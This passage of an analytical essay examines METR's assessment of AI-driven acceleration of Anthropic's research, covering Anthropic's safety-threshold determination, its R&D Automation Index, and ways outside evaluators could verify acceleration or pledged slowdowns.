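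After reading METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, and Anthropic soon reached a similar conclusion. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", but the next day it told investors in an amended prospectus that it had determined that the threshold had been met. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on current ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

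On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy. Five days later, investors received the company's determination on the threshold, but as Zinner quotes it, it gives no speed-up figure or range.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October also depends on whether the threshold applies to overall acceleration or only to AI's contribution. In August, Anthropic compared its pace with how fast it would have worked without AI. If only AI's contribution counts, an overall doubling with an 80% share for AI falls short, at about 1.7 times. With that share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times its earlier level before AI alone had doubled it, again ignoring the help AI already gave in the earlier period.

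Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The company reported in September that this share had risen from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the index doesn't measure whether research is getting faster, since Claude could lead a quarter of the projects without finishing them any sooner than people would have.

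### What a second assessor could check

METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to work that is hard to specify. The AECI mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, but there is no known correct answer to which experiment to run next. In METR's own tests in November, public models were much less successful on open-ended work. METR did not observe a bottleneck, but choosing good experiments could become one if AI's research judgement improves slowly.

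An experiment would give METR far better evidence about the cause than staff opinions do. Anthropic could give randomly chosen research teams its newest model a month later than other teams and compare how much the two groups achieved. The comparison would miss some benefits, because teams share their discoveries, but it would separate the effect of AI from that of hiring, since both groups would belong to the same growing company.

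METR's assessment also can't show whether other companies are accelerating. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is weak evidence of the pace of research inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because METR did not examine their internal data for this work. Repeating the assessment at five companies at once would take about 12 people, roughly a third of METR's staff.

A second group could check the Anthropic result by analysing the same raw data before seeing METR's answer. If that group estimated 1.2 where METR estimated 2, readers would know that the result depended heavily on the assessor's judgement. The check would be most convincing if the group came from outside METR's social circle and could run the unreleased models itself.

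Evaluators with continuing access could also check whether a company is slowing down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He also said that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. METR's embedded staff could probably confirm both dates from internal records. The 14-day rule would be harder to check, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.
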